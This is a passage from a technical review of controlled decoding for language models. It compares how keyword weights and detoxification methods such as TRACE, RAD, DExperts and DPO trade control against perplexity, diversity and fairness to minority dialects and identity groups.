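| snow | −6.90 | −1.0 | −7.90 | −8.90 | **−16.90** |

At a weight of 1, the decoder ignores the keyword "snow". At 2, it selects "winter" and can include "snow" later. At 10, it inserts the keyword immediately, producing "during the snow".

Tu and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 10 on CommonGen with Falcon-7B-Instruct. Every weight from 1 to 10 gave higher keyword coverage than no control, but they warn that too large a weight hurts performance. Even the outputs they print from LLaMA-2-13B-Chat include some damaged sentences. For the keywords "piece", "throw", "air", "pumpkin" and "pick", the scored search wrote "She picked up a piece of air and threw it pumpkins". Ordinary beam search wrote a sensible sentence about throwing a piece of pumpkin into the air, though it misspelled "pumpkin". Adding the score still raised average BLEU-4,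 so such sentences must be a minority or lower BLEU-4 only slightly. On ELI5, human raters gave answers decoded with the score 4.0 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 3.8 for beam search and 3.6 for greedy decoding, but the comparison covered only 30 questions.

As Weng and colleagues raised the multiplier that sharpens TRACE's satisfaction scores from 1 to 1.8, toxicity fell and perplexity rose. Sharpening had a larger effect on political content:

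| Control on GPT-2 Large | Average political score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.169 | 25.7 |
| Political | 0.333 | 29.3 |
| Political, sharpened | 0.506 | 32.5 |
| Non-toxic | 0.168 | 27.3 |
| Non-toxic and political | 0.344 | 29.7 |

Political content doubled, then tripled, with about the same rise in perplexity each time. Combining the two constraints raised perplexity by 4.0 points, less than the 5.2-point sum of their separate increases.

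Detoxification should reduce fluency even less than this. By the earlier estimate, about 1.2% of GPT-2's continuations are toxic, so removing only those would hardly change average perplexity. Without sharpening, TRACE raised perplexity by 8%, so most of the increase probably comes from changes to text that was already harmless.

Removing the last few toxic continuations can harm fluency the most. In Deng and Raffel's results for GPT-2 Large, raising RAD's weight from 100 to 300 hardly lowered toxicity probability but increased perplexity by almost half. Liu and colleagues found a smooth trade-off for DExperts when they varied α from −3.4 to 3.4 in a sentiment test. They chose 3.2 because any further loss of fluency would have brought a smaller gain in control. They report a very similar curve for toxicity.

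A decoder can improve the trade-off by leaving safe text alone, as MuCoLa does once the toxicity score is below a threshold. Kumar and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01 on 100 prompts. Stricter thresholds reduced toxicity with little change in perplexity, though in their sentiment experiments a stricter constraint reduced diversity. Singh and colleagues tested a similar idea on Mistral 7B, where a classifier decides when to remove toxic directions from the model's internal vector:

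| Intervention | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 7.7 |
| Always, last layer | 31.4% | 9.2 |
| Always, several layers | 32.7% | 8.5 |
| Only when the classifier predicts toxicity | 28.6% | 8.6 |

The selective version had lower toxicity and lower perplexity than constant intervention at the last layer.

The best weight also depends on the base model, so a developer may need to retune it when switching models. *UniDetox* (2025), which uses text distilled from GPT-2 XL to detoxify other models, reports that DExperts and two other methods gave more variable results than its own method on OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B.

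### Low perplexity and repetition

Lower perplexity can mean better text or merely more predictable text. Suppose a model writes a sentence of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, so its perplexity is 10. If the model then repeats the sentence, the second copy is easy to predict, and each of its tokens might have a probability of 0.8. The perplexity of all ten tokens is then √(10 × 1.25), or about 3.5, so the repetition improves the score even though it makes the text worse.

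Kumar and colleagues rank methods by how close their perplexity is to that of uncontrolled text. In their sentiment test, FUDGE had a lower perplexity than plain GPT-2 (10.3 compared with 38.6), but also a lower distinct-1 (0.51 compared with 0.64). FUDGE also had the lowest perplexity and the lowest distinct-1 in their toxicity test. Weng and colleagues copied FUDGE's results from the toxicity test but give its average maximum toxicity as 0.302 instead of 0.437. The original table lists 0.302 for DExperts, so this looks like a copying error.

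A model can also write good sentences that are nearly the same every time. Each sentence would have low perplexity and no internal repetition, so the problem would show only when samples are compared. Entropy measures how much the samples vary. It is the average of −log p(continuation | prompt) over the model's own samples, where p is the probability the model gives the continuation. A model that always writes the same continuation has an entropy of zero.

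In the GPT-2 Large experiment by Weng and colleagues, DPO lowered perplexity from 25.6 to 21.6 but also caused the drop in entropy described earlier, from 52.1 to 39.5. With TRACE, entropy was 52.5. If the entropies are in nats and each continuation has 20 tokens, plain GPT-2 has 2.6 nats per token, equivalent to choosing among 13.5 equally likely tokens at each step. The equivalent number is 7.2 after DPO and 13.8 with TRACE. DPO's lower perplexity therefore came with much less varied output, while TRACE kept the base model's variety.

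Weng and colleagues take DPO's low perplexity as a sign of repetitive or unnatural text. The GPT-4o mini ratings only partly support this, because on Gemma 2B, DPO's text was rated more fluent than even the uncontrolled model's. DPO probably made the text more uniform without making it read badly. This uniformity may be acceptable for an assistant that gives each user one answer, but it matters more for story writing, or for best-of-N, which needs different answers to choose from.

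Tu and colleagues rescored only the top 50 tokens to save time, and report that this made the output slightly less diverse. In the *UniDetox* experiments, adding a safety instruction before the prompt significantly reduced diversity but did little to reduce toxicity.

High average perplexity should be interpreted with the same care, because a few broken outputs can dominate it. Liu and colleagues traced PPLM's poor fluency in their sentiment test to occasional outputs with extremely high perplexity. Keyword control with an ordinary hidden Markov model satisfied every constraint on CommonGen at an average perplexity of 36.0, but the worst sentence had a perplexity of 1,570. With LTLA, the average fell only to 34.2, but the worst case fell to 672, which users would notice more than the change in the average.

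### Dialects and minority groups

An average over all prompts can also hide harm to particular groups. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested detoxified models on inputs in different dialects and inputs that mentioned different identity groups. In both automatic and human evaluations, detoxification made the models less useful for African-American English and for text that mentions minorities. The detoxification methods they considered include PPLM and GeDi.

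They trace the harm to false associations in toxicity datasets. If abusive comments often mention gay people, a classifier can learn to treat the word "gay" as evidence of abuse. A decoder that relies on this classifier then avoids the word even in harmless sentences. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) likewise found that a toxicity classifier's bias passes to the language model.

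A high control weight can greatly enlarge a small bias. Suppose the base model is completing "My neighbour is", and both "gay" and "retired" are harmless. A biased classifier gives them non-toxicity scores of 0.95 and 0.98. The table shows the factor by which each rule would change the probability of "gay" relative to "retired", if every method worked from these same scores:

| Rule | Factor |
|---|---|
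| Exact reweighting | 0.97 |
| TRACE, multiplier of 1.8 | almost 1 |
| DExperts, α = 2 | 0.15 |
| RAD, weight of 100 | 0.05 |

Exact reweighting would make "gay" 3% less likely relative to "retired", while RAD would make it 20 times less likely. TRACE's sharpening does little harm here because both scores are high. But TRACE's classifier gives each word one weight for all contexts, so if it learned a low weight for "gay", that weight would apply even in harmless sentences.

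The usual measures would miss most of this damage. If perplexity doubled from 25 to 50 on the 1% of test prompts written in a minority dialect and stayed at 25 on the rest, the average would rise only to 25.25. The toxicity score could even improve if the model stopped mentioning minority groups, because Perspective tends to flag those mentions. A developer would have to measure fluency separately for each dialect and group, as Xu and colleagues did, to see the damage.

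Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same bias in hate-speech classifiers and warn that detoxification could harm the people it should protect. They therefore added human ratings of toxicity. They also call for systems that users can adapt to their own experience of language, including a group's reclaimed use of slurs, which a fixed list of banned words can't distinguish from abuse.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* also found a gap between automatic toxicity scores and what people perceive as toxic. It concludes that once a model's automatic scores are very low, they have limited room to improve. Raising the control weight beyond that point may therefore bring readers little benefit, while increasing the effect of any bias in the classifier.
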